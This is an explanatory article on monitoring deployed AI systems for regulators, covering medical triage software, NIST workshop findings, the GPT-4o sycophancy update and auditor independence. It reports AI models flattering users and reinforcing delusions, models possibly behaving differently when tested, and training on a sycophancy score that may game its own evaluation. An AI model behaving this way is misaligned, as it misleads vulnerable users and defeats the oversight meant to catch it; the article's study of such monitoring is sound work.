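# Monitoring deployed AI systems for outside regulatory oversight

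## What it means to monitor an AI system after release

Post-deployment monitoring is any repeated measurement of an AI system and its effects once the system is in real use. The system may be a program that reads medical scans, a chatbot, the general-purpose model underneath the chatbot, or the software that drives a car. Engineers monitored running software long before modern AI, largely to make sure that it stayed up and responded quickly. AI systems are harder to monitor because their outputs can get worse, or simply change, even when every server is working properly.

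A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Buyers call it the vendor. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the system in its own work. Many providers and deployers run quality monitoring for their own purposes, to keep the product working and users satisfied. A regulator needs an oversight instrument, which is a measurement whose design, data and results an outside authority can control or check. The companies that sell or run a system hold most of the evidence about it in use, so the regulator starts at a disadvantage.

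### Why tests before release fall short

Providers usually test their systems before release. These tests are useful, but even careful testing cannot settle how a system will behave in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the fact that most such tests run in controlled settings. Real users ask questions that the testers did not include.

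Many AI models can also give different answers to the same input, so a test only samples what the system might do. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will probably miss it, but a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten such answers daily. Rao and colleagues note that some models can also recognise that they are in a test, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside one.

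A test result applies only to the version and setting tested, and both can change after release. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that people find uses the provider never planned for, and that deployers connect the system to a web browser, a calculator or another AI system, any of which can alter its performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that vendors regularly update even mammography software that regulators have already cleared.

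Even a very large test on past data can fail to show how an AI system will perform on live cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service, then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The live data differed enough from the old data that the system needed a new threshold for calling a scan suspicious.

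### Drift, changed behaviour and harm

A monitor can watch for drift, for changed behaviour or for harm. These have different causes and leave different evidence, though people often confuse them. An example that illustrates all three is software that checks emergency CT scans for bleeding inside the skull and moves scans with suspected bleeds up the radiologist's reading list.

In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran one such product, made by Aidoc, for three months in the emergency department of Geneva University Hospitals. They hid its output from the doctors and switched off the reordering of the list. Afterwards they compared its output with the senior radiologist's final report, which served as the ground truth, the correct answer used to judge a system's output. Of 2,153 scans, 331 showed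 a bleed. The software caught 84% of the bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 94.4% of the scans without one (its specificity). The trainee radiologists on call had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 99.6%.

Drift is a change in the world around a system that itself stays the same. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from those on which the provider validated the system. In concept drift, the correct output for a given input changes. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists four sources of drift in medical imaging. New kinds of patient and new scanners bring data drift, while revised diagnostic criteria and revised reporting standards can bring concept drift.

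The Geneva figures show how much the mix of patients can affect the software's sensitivity. It caught 97.7% of cases with several kinds of bleeding at once, but only 58.5% of those with a subdural bleed alone (blood under the brain's outer membrane), which made up a fifth of the total. If that share doubled (say, because the local population aged) and nothing else changed, overall sensitivity would fall from 84% to about 78%. Pedrini and colleagues also collected results for the same product from other hospitals, where sensitivity ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%. They think that differences in patients, study methods and the frequency of bleeds may explain the spread, so it does not measure drift at any one hospital. A vendor's single figure is still a poor guide to the sensitivity a particular hospital will get.

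Changed behaviour is a change in the system itself, so that the same input now produces a different output. An update is the obvious cause, though a new instruction or safety filter can have the same effect. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* compared an early and a later prototype of a bleed detector on the same 996 scans, 103 of which showed a bleed. The later prototype found 91 bleeds instead of 80 and raised 44 false alarms instead of 22. Most doctors would probably call that an improvement, but a hospital that did not know about the update would notice twice as many false alarms and might well look for the cause in its patients or scanners.

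Harm is what happens to people. With a tool that reorders a queue, harm can come from waiting, because the scans it does not flag go behind the ones it does. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, all at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worked this out mathematically. The average wait of a patient who has the urgent condition is

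W = Se × W₊ + (1 − Se) × W₋

where Se is the sensitivity, W₊ the average wait of a flagged scan and W₋ that of an unflagged one. They took the average performance reported for 82 FDA-cleared triage devices, 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. They assumed a single radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and needs ten minutes per scan, with the condition present in one scan in ten. The tool then saves a patient with the condition about 36 minutes on average.

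That average conceals some losers. Under the same assumptions every scan would wait about 40 minutes without the tool. With it, a flagged scan waits about 2 minutes and an unflagged one about 49. So the one ill patient in twenty whom the software misses waits longer because the hospital bought it. With Geneva's sensitivity and specificity the average saving would still be about 32 minutes, but nearly one ill patient in six would lose time. (The model is also generous to the tool, since it assumes that the radiologist drops everything for a flagged scan.)

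Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of harm. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled 45 studies in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* and found that sensitivity was 7–8% lower in clinical use than on benchmark data. Yet the time from a patient's arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 to 68 minutes where hospitals used the software. A drop in accuracy is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that anyone has been harmed. Steady accuracy does not rule out harm either, and *From model failure to system harm* warns that monitoring only accuracy can miss delays, extra workload and effects on particular groups of patients.

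### Who holds which information

Different parties tend to hold different kinds of evidence. Stein and Dunlop, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describe the chain of parties for general-purpose models, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples.

A model's provider knows how it built the model and what it has changed since. A host runs the model on its servers, as Microsoft does for a model from the French company Mistral, and can count how much each customer uses the model and in which industries. An application builder such as Duolingo, which put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a language course, receives what its users type. The host processes that material too, but its customers expect confidentiality. One company can fill all these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.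 But if a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and there may be no central host to ask for records.

The deployer often knows the outcome. A hospital, for example, has the final radiology report and the patient's later record. The affected person may not know that an AI system was involved. A patient whose scan waited 49 minutes cannot tell that it would otherwise have waited 40. No single party has all of this information, so finding out whether an update made the software miss more bleeds requires someone to compare the vendor's version history with the hospital's final reports.

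The regulator comes last in this chain and mostly sees what others pass on. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes, however, that a system on the market produces outside evidence whether or not its provider discloses anything, because users complain, researchers probe it and competitors scrutinise it. A system that a company uses only internally produces none of this evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, argues that a formal report to the EU authorities can be accurate when filed and still miss the effects that matter most.

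### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest survey of these difficulties is AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST published in March 2026. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists, and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way, into six categories of monitoring.

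| Category | What it asks | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift is hard to detect; good ground truth is scarce; baselines and alarm thresholds are missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines; costs go beyond computing |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and systems change each other; little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
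| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour by the system is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service; the rules are complicated and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit are undeveloped; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over many people; freely downloadable models are hard to follow |

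Other problems affect all six. Practitioners lack trusted standards for methods and tools, and a measure that suits one use may not suit another. Detailed logs can expose private information. Companies share little about incidents, partly because they have few incentives to report them and much of the information is proprietary. New versions arrive faster than human reviewers can check them, and monitoring costs money and needs staff who are hard to find. One participant asked the question most relevant to regulators: "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" The workshops also did not settle who should monitor, how often, or where monitoring ends and auditing begins.

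Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the papers, which the NIST team reads as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. This guess is reasonable, but it rests on what a self-selected group chose to mention. The report records practitioners' views and does not test any monitoring method. Its quotations come from notes and are unnamed. Its lists show that somebody raised a problem, but not how common or serious the problem is, so the report is best read as an agenda. It covers only the AI system and the components around it, not how widely AI has spread or its effects on the economy.

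### Linking use to harm

Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect three kinds of information, including what NIST left out: which applications and industries use a model, how people use those applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Governments would then link these to one another and to specific remedies, such as a new safeguard or a correction to a deployed system.

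Linking incident reports to usage data helps investigators estimate how often a system fails. Ten reports of missed bleeds suggest a far higher failure rate if the software read a thousand scans than if it read a million, and incident reports alone do not include that total. Linking can also show how far a problem may extend. In recruitment, one of the paper's examples, if usage data show that many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, a discrimination complaint against one employer may reflect a bias that is turning people away across the industry. Linked records would not prove that the software caused the harm, but they would help an investigator decide where to look.

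One proposal lists data that a government could request first. It could ask hosts for the volume of use by industry and region, and the minutes of downtime each month. Application builders could supply the purposes for which people use their products, how far those products can operate other software, and chat logs from users who consent. Governments would add incident reports and figures on misuse, such as refused requests and closed accounts. They could obtain the data by agreement or by law. Voluntary arrangements are quicker to set up, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical.

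Several of these measures have drawbacks, which the paper lists. A company that must publish its misuse figures has a reason to detect less misuse. Users who agree to share their chats differ from those who refuse, and may write differently once they know someone is reading. Figures on usage by industry can reveal a gap in the market to competitors. Industry-funded monitoring can also turn out badly, according to the paper, unless the incentives are right.

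This position paper takes its evidence from other fields. Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from payment companies, so regular data feeds from private firms are at least feasible. It is less clear whether they would make AI safer. Incident reporting in hospitals works best when standard corrective actions follow the reports. Accident investigation boards have sharply cut transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

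## How a regulator's instrument differs from a developer's quality monitoring

Much of the data that Stein and colleagues want governments to collect already passes through monitoring tools that companies built for themselves. A regulator could save time and money by using those tools unchanged, but a developer monitors its product mainly to decide whether to release, fix or withdraw a version. A figure good enough for that decision may not help a regulator compare two companies or prove that one of them broke the law.

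### What developers' tools do well

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, sets out the logic of these tools formally. (The SDLC is the software development lifecycle, the steps from planning a program to maintaining it.) The developer writes a specification with three parts: a fixed set of test cases D, a list of measures m₁, m₂ and so on, and a threshold τ for each measure. The measures might include accuracy, response time, cost or the rate of toxic answers. A version c of the system, with behaviour B(c), is acceptable if

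mⱼ(B(c), D) ≤ τⱼ for every measure j

with the sign reversed where a higher score is better. Engineers run this check before a release. They see only a sample of the system's behaviour, so they can also cap the probability of passing a version that should have failed. They keep checking after release, because drift can push a version out of the acceptable range.

A version in this sense includes the program code, the data, the model's weights, the standing instructions and the machines it runs on. A developer that records all of these can trace a bad output back to the exact code and data that produced it, which no outsider can do. Dashboards continuously track errors, delays and costs. In an A/B test, the company runs an experiment on real users by giving some the new version and others the old one. User ratings cost little to collect, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went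 wrong. Automated graders, which are AI models that score other models' answers, can read far more conversations than any human team.

These tools can be very precise once engineers know what to look for. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced complaints about the company's Claude models in August and September 2025 to three bugs, one of which sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic reported that this bug affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour, and that about 30% of users of its programming tool, Claude Code, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. An outsider who sent 100 separate requests in the early weeks would have had a 45% chance of seeing no affected requests. The chance of missing the bug was higher for anyone testing from a single account, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as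 the first.

Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the bugs appeared.

### The two compared

| | Developer's quality monitoring | Regulator's oversight instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is this version good enough to release or keep? | Does the system in use meet a public standard, and is it hurting anyone? |
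| Metric | Whatever tracks reliability, satisfaction and use; may change with each release | A published measure with a link to harm or a legal duty; stays the same long enough to show a trend |
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | The authority or the legislature |
| Population covered | The company's own users, often a small test group or those who click a rating button | Everyone the system affects, including non-users and small vulnerable groups |
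| Comparability | Mostly with the company's own previous version | Across companies and over time |
| Retention of records | As long as engineers need them and company policy allows | Long enough for an investigation and an appeal |
| Who can alter them | The developer's staff | Nobody, without leaving a trace that the authority can see |
| What follows from an alert | Engineers fix the problem, reverse the change or decide to live with it | The authority has to respond, and the company has to answer |

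The right-hand column describes an ideal that regulators are still some way from meeting. In a request for comments that closed on 1 December, the FDA (2025) asked the public for good methods of measuring how AI medical devices perform in real use and detecting changes over time.

Whoever chooses the test cases, measures and thresholds in Alenezi's formula also decides what counts as a failure. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, it had cut by 65–80% the ChatGPT responses to distressed users that fell short of its "desired behavior". That may well be a real improvement, but OpenAI defined the desired behaviour itself, and a rival with a laxer definition could report a larger cut even if its product were worse.

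New UN rules for automated driving share features of both a developer's quality monitoring and a regulator's instrument, because manufacturers do the measuring but regulators have decided what they must record. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must continuously monitor and report the performance of their vehicles, and each vehicle must carry a data store that keeps safety-relevant records available for oversight. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a duty in the draft to report "critical and significant occurrences".

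Drug regulators go further and run the reporting channels themselves, so a company with something to hide does not control them. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends their systems, FAERS in the United States and EudraVigilance in the European Union, as a model for AI. Both track products in everyday use. The paper adds that such a system must detect rare, severe cases, which matter more here than the average.

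### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of developers' monitoring going wrong concerns GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

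Before release, OpenAI's model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. These users were also more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

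Some expert testers, however, told the company that the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had not listed it for hands-on testing, and none of its release evaluations tracked it. With no test that could have settled the matter, managers had to choose between good numbers and a few people's impressions, and OpenAI later called their decision to go with the numbers "the wrong call".

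The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd praise, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

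Few regulators could have acted that fast, and the company's live monitoring deserves some credit for it. The A/B test also correctly measured what users preferred. But OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it, and a model that has learned to win approval will pass a test of approval, however large the test group.

The remedy had the same weakness. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, and it probably was more balanced than the April update. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was one of those that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. The company kept it because it did not want to lose the accompanying gains in mathematics, science and coding. The problem was over by Tuesday when measured against the previous release, but it might not have been when measured against a fixed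 standard.

### What an outside instrument would have had to measure

An outside instrument would have had to measure flattery itself, in conversations where it can do damage, rather than whether users enjoyed it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this kind in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They wrote 14 opening prompts involving conspiracy theories, mania, delusions and pseudoscience, and had another AI model play the user for 20 turns. Human graders then marked each reply for behaviours such as sycophancy, reinforcing a delusion, pushing back or suggesting outside help. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much of the bad behaviour per turn as its successor, GPT-5. The study came too late to measure the April update, but a regulator could have run a similar test on the Friday the update came out.

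A regulator's instrument would have to test the product that people use. Most researchers test models through the API, a channel meant for programmers, because they can automate it. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface. They also found that one API model reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart. A single test, or a test through the wrong channel, could have led a regulator to wrongly accuse or clear OpenAI.

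The result would also have needed an absolute scale. OpenAI added its own sycophancy measure after the rollback, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Kirgis and colleagues found a change in the same direction. But the card gives no starting rate for the live traffic, so a 75% fall could mean a drop from 4% of replies to 1%, or from 40% to 10%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If its evaluation relies on a similar scorer, the model was in effect trained to do well on that evaluation.

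Outside researchers have begun to build measures that work on any company's chatbot. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents eight items, each scored from 1 to 5, and tests models from three companies as automatic raters of 838 conversations between people and chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared flattery and agreement across models of different ages and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy on those two measures. According to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025), 42 US state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies demanding that they deal with sycophantic and delusional outputs. A common measure would be useful to the attorneys general because each company can otherwise answer with its own figure.

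Test conversations cannot show how many real people were harmed. To measure that, the instrument would have needed data from OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in April 2025 even OpenAI's own investigators were searching conversations only for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. After the release of GPT-5, the company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their distress would not show in an average satisfaction score.

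### How often companies find the problem first

A few insiders had doubts in the GPT-4o case, but public uproar made the problem clear. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to find out how typical this is. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, and kept the 1,123 from 2020 to 2026 that concerned governance after release. Excluding deliberate misuse and pure misinformation left 568. Two rounds of manual review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, leaving 480. They then used automated analysis to search the reports and their structured data for signs that nine legal or voluntary provisions had worked as intended.

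Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456. The study compared the two groups' compliance with Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market. It classed about 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as fully or partly compliant, against about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). For NIST's voluntary risk management framework, the figures were 95.8% and 58.1%. Mumtaz and colleagues infer that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of compliance, and plausibly a cause of it.

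The Article 72 comparison is partly circular. Incidents were coded for compliance with the article based on monitoring keywords and how the incident had come to light. An incident that a company's own monitoring detected was therefore more likely to be coded as compliant, so the study was to some extent correlating the method of detection with itself. A significance test (p < 0.001) does not correct for this. The EU also adopted the Act only in June 2024, so for earlier incidents "non-compliant" can only mean that the reports contain no sign of such monitoring, which journalists may not have mentioned.

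The 5% is unreliable for a different reason, which Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that public databases rely mainly on media reports and public disclosures, while the companies hold the operating data. Problems that a company finds and fixes itself are rarely reported in the media. Suppose that companies and outsiders each found 1,000 problems, and that 24 of the companies' finds and 456 of the outsiders' entered the database. The internal share would again be 5%, even though internal monitoring had caught half of the problems. The 24 that did become public also probably come from companies that are better than average at keeping and publishing records, and with so few cases, coding two or three of them differently would noticeably change the result.

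So the study doesn't show how much companies' monitoring catches. It does give a fair idea of what a regulator would have to work with if it relied on the public record, which is almost entirely what outsiders noticed. Similarly, a participant in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that current monitoring relies on incidents, which depend on news coverage.

Companies' own accounts of their failures have the same bias, since a company has little reason to publish a long explanation of a fault that nobody outside noticed. They are still good evidence of how internal checks can fail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its programming tool worse. One of them, an instruction to keep answers short, showed no sign of trouble in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic already had the means to detect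 the fault, but its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained, and one of those evaluations showed a 3% drop.

### A specification for an oversight instrument

A regulator that wants to commission an instrument, or to decide whether to accept a company's figures, could hold it to eight requirements:

- Independence: the authority can choose or check the test cases, repeat the scoring and publish the result without the company's consent. This matters because vendors gain from good figures.
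- Comparability: every company applies the same definitions to the same kinds of case and reports absolute rates with their denominators, as well as percentage changes.
- Known error rates: the operator has measured how often the instrument misses a real problem and how often it raises a false alarm, using cases with independently established answers.
- Coverage: the results include every version, language, region and access channel that matters, with separate figures for small groups at high risk.
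- Timeliness: measurements come often enough to catch a short-lived change, and the company gives notice of updates, including minor ones.
- Tamper resistance: the authority or a third party receives a copy of the records as the system creates them, so that later edits show up.
- Privacy: the instrument collects no more personal data than the question requires, and test conversations take the place of real ones where they can.
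- Usefulness as legal evidence: the records show which version the operator tested, when, how and by whom, in enough detail for the company to contest the finding.

Error rates matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that an automated grader catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 2% of replies are truly sycophantic, it will flag 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7% of them, and most of those flags will be wrong. If the company then halves the true rate to 1%, the flagged share only falls to 5.85%, so a 50% improvement looks like one of 13%. A regulator that knows both error rates can work back to the true figure:

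true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%. This calculation needs separate rates for misses and false alarms, which a single agreement figure does not provide. For example, the GPT-5 system card reports that an automated grader of factual accuracy agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to spot more real errors than the reviewers did, so human graders are also an imperfect standard. The two in the study by Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately on individual turns (a correlation of 0.41), although the main results held whichever grader the study used.

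Current law is poorly suited to AI systems that change quickly. The April update was fully live from a Friday to about the following Tuesday, and a quarterly report might have left it out. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the EU AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before they put a system on the market, and that providers can generally meet their duty to update these through periodic reports. Since a model can change within weeks, a test may be impossible to repeat by the time a case reaches court, so the operator has to save the full conversation and the version details on the day of the test.

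A regulator can build on the monitoring that developers already do. Developers' version records are the best evidence of what changed and when, provided the regulator gets its own copy. Their logs cover faults that affect less than 1% of requests, which outside testers will often miss. A developer can also run a regulator's measure on its own servers and share only the totals, so that private conversations stay on those servers. Rao and colleagues caution that the standard tools for monitoring machine learning cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need, so a regulator that adopted these tools would need to add measures of its own.

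The GPT-4o case suggests that adding a measure for a regulator could take little extra work. The A/B test was already running in April 2025, with real users on both the old and new versions. A regulator could have required OpenAI to score a random sample of replies from each version for sycophancy and to report both rates before the full release. This was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and a few months after the rollback OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in its own A/B tests of GPT-5. The requirement would have helped only if someone at the regulator had thought to ask about sycophancy beforehand.

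## Who should run the monitoring, given vendors' conflicts of interest

If a regulator had required OpenAI to score its A/B test for sycophancy, the regulator would still have depended on OpenAI to do the scoring and report the result. Everyone who can measure a deployed AI system has some stake in the results. How much that stake matters depends largely on who pays for the monitoring, who grants access to the system and who can end the arrangement when the results are unwelcome.

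A company with a conflict of interest can usually make its product look better without inventing numbers. It can choose a metric that suits the product, set the threshold where the product passes, or report a problem late and leave out the worst part. It can also withhold findings, which is very hard for outsiders to prove because a suppressed study looks the same to them as one that was never written. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes one dispute over suppression, in which OpenAI denied the accusation and said that it had expanded its work on economics.

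### Five possible monitors

| Who monitors | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can end the arrangement | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider | Nobody needs to, since it already has the data | The provider | Flattering metrics and thresholds; late reports or none |
| The deployer | The deployer, sometimes with incentives from the vendor | The provider, for anything inside the system; the deployer already holds the outcomes | The deployer | Silence about a tool it chose to buy; no measurement at all where staff are short |
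| A monitor paid by the provider | The provider | The provider | The provider | Lenient findings, in the hope of more work |
| A monitor paid from a common fund | All providers through a levy, or taxpayers or donors | The provider, unless the law compels it | Whoever runs the fund | Caution towards companies that could withdraw access; pressure from large contributors |
| The regulator | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The law | The legislature | Slow or shallow work for lack of experts; reluctance to criticise a product it approved |

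A provider's own monitoring can fail even when everyone involved is honest. Williams and Scurrell point out in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that the staff who attack a company's system to find its faults are mostly adult technical professionals. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child, so the company's testers may never think to try it.

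A deployer has better reasons than a vendor to want to know when a system fails, since its own patients or customers suffer. But Williams and Scurrell cite figures showing that fewer than half of organisations monitor their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that only 9% of small firms do. Deployers also have some reason not to look, since a hospital that discovers its software has been missing bleeds may have to explain why it bought the software, and perhaps compensate patients.

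Companies can't fire a regulator, but a regulator may struggle to hire people who understand the newest systems. It can bring in a specialist instead, as the FDA has done with ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation.

Williams and Scurrell cite financial auditing, aviation and medicines as precedents for independent oversight of AI. Auditing is an awkward precedent because companies normally choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on how that arrangement affects the accuracy of auditors' reports comes from factories in India.

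### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses the audit firm and pays it. As safeguards, the Gujarat High Court, which created the scheme, required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who file inaccurate reports.

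*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the scheme produced largely false information anyway. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

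The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and at the same spots, typically about ten days later. These repeats are called back-checks. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.
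- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

They also ran back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit was 73% for the auditors but only 19% for the back-checks. An auditor who makes up a figure has good reason to pick one just under the limit, because it passes without standing out.

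Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as compliant, while back-checks found that 56% were. The new rules cut that 29-point gap by about 80%, to roughly five points. Attracting better auditors does not fully explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once in the second year and reported higher pollution readings under the new rules.

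The plants also responded by polluting less. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, with most of the fall at the dirtiest plants. Plant owners had reason to care what a truthful report would show, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations and had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

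The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant can pay the auditor on the side. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford to take the samples. The researchers do have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

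The new rules also only partly fixed the problem, as 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. The auditors' pay came from money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether an industry would keep paying into such a pool, or whether large contributors would try to control it.

### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that a company can replace has the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor that a factory can replace. Back-checks may work even better for AI. In Gujarat, the original smoke had gone by the time the second team arrived, so some differences between the readings were natural. A second team checking an AI system can re-score exactly the same scans or conversations, provided someone has kept them and nobody has removed the unfavorable ones.

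The size of the market matters more. If an auditor falsifies its reports on ten plants, and each report has an independent 20% chance of being back-checked, the chance that at least one false report is back-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For an evaluator that reports on one AI company once a year, the chance that year is only 20%, so an authority would need to back-check nearly every report to match the 89%.

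Random assignment has the same problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could in principle measure any plant. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and those that can have different specialities. Medical software is closer to the Gujarat case, because one product may run in hundreds of hospitals and many radiologists are qualified to re-read a sample of its scans.

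Pollution auditors also had standard equipment for taking readings and a legal limit to compare them with. Regulators have no agreed measure of sycophancy and no agreed limit on it, as the GPT-4o case showed. If an evaluator and a back-checker define sycophancy differently, their results will differ even if both are honest, and paying evaluators for accuracy would reward them for copying the back-checker's definition.

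An AI evaluator usually also needs the company to grant it access. Truthful reports alone probably would not have cleaned up Gujarat's factories if the regulator had never punished anyone. An AI regulator that copied the audit scheme without comparable powers might get better information but little change in companies' behaviour.

### Epic's sepsis model

A vendor that chooses a favourable definition can mislead buyers as much as one that reports a false measurement. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic both made the model and supplied the figures on how well it worked.

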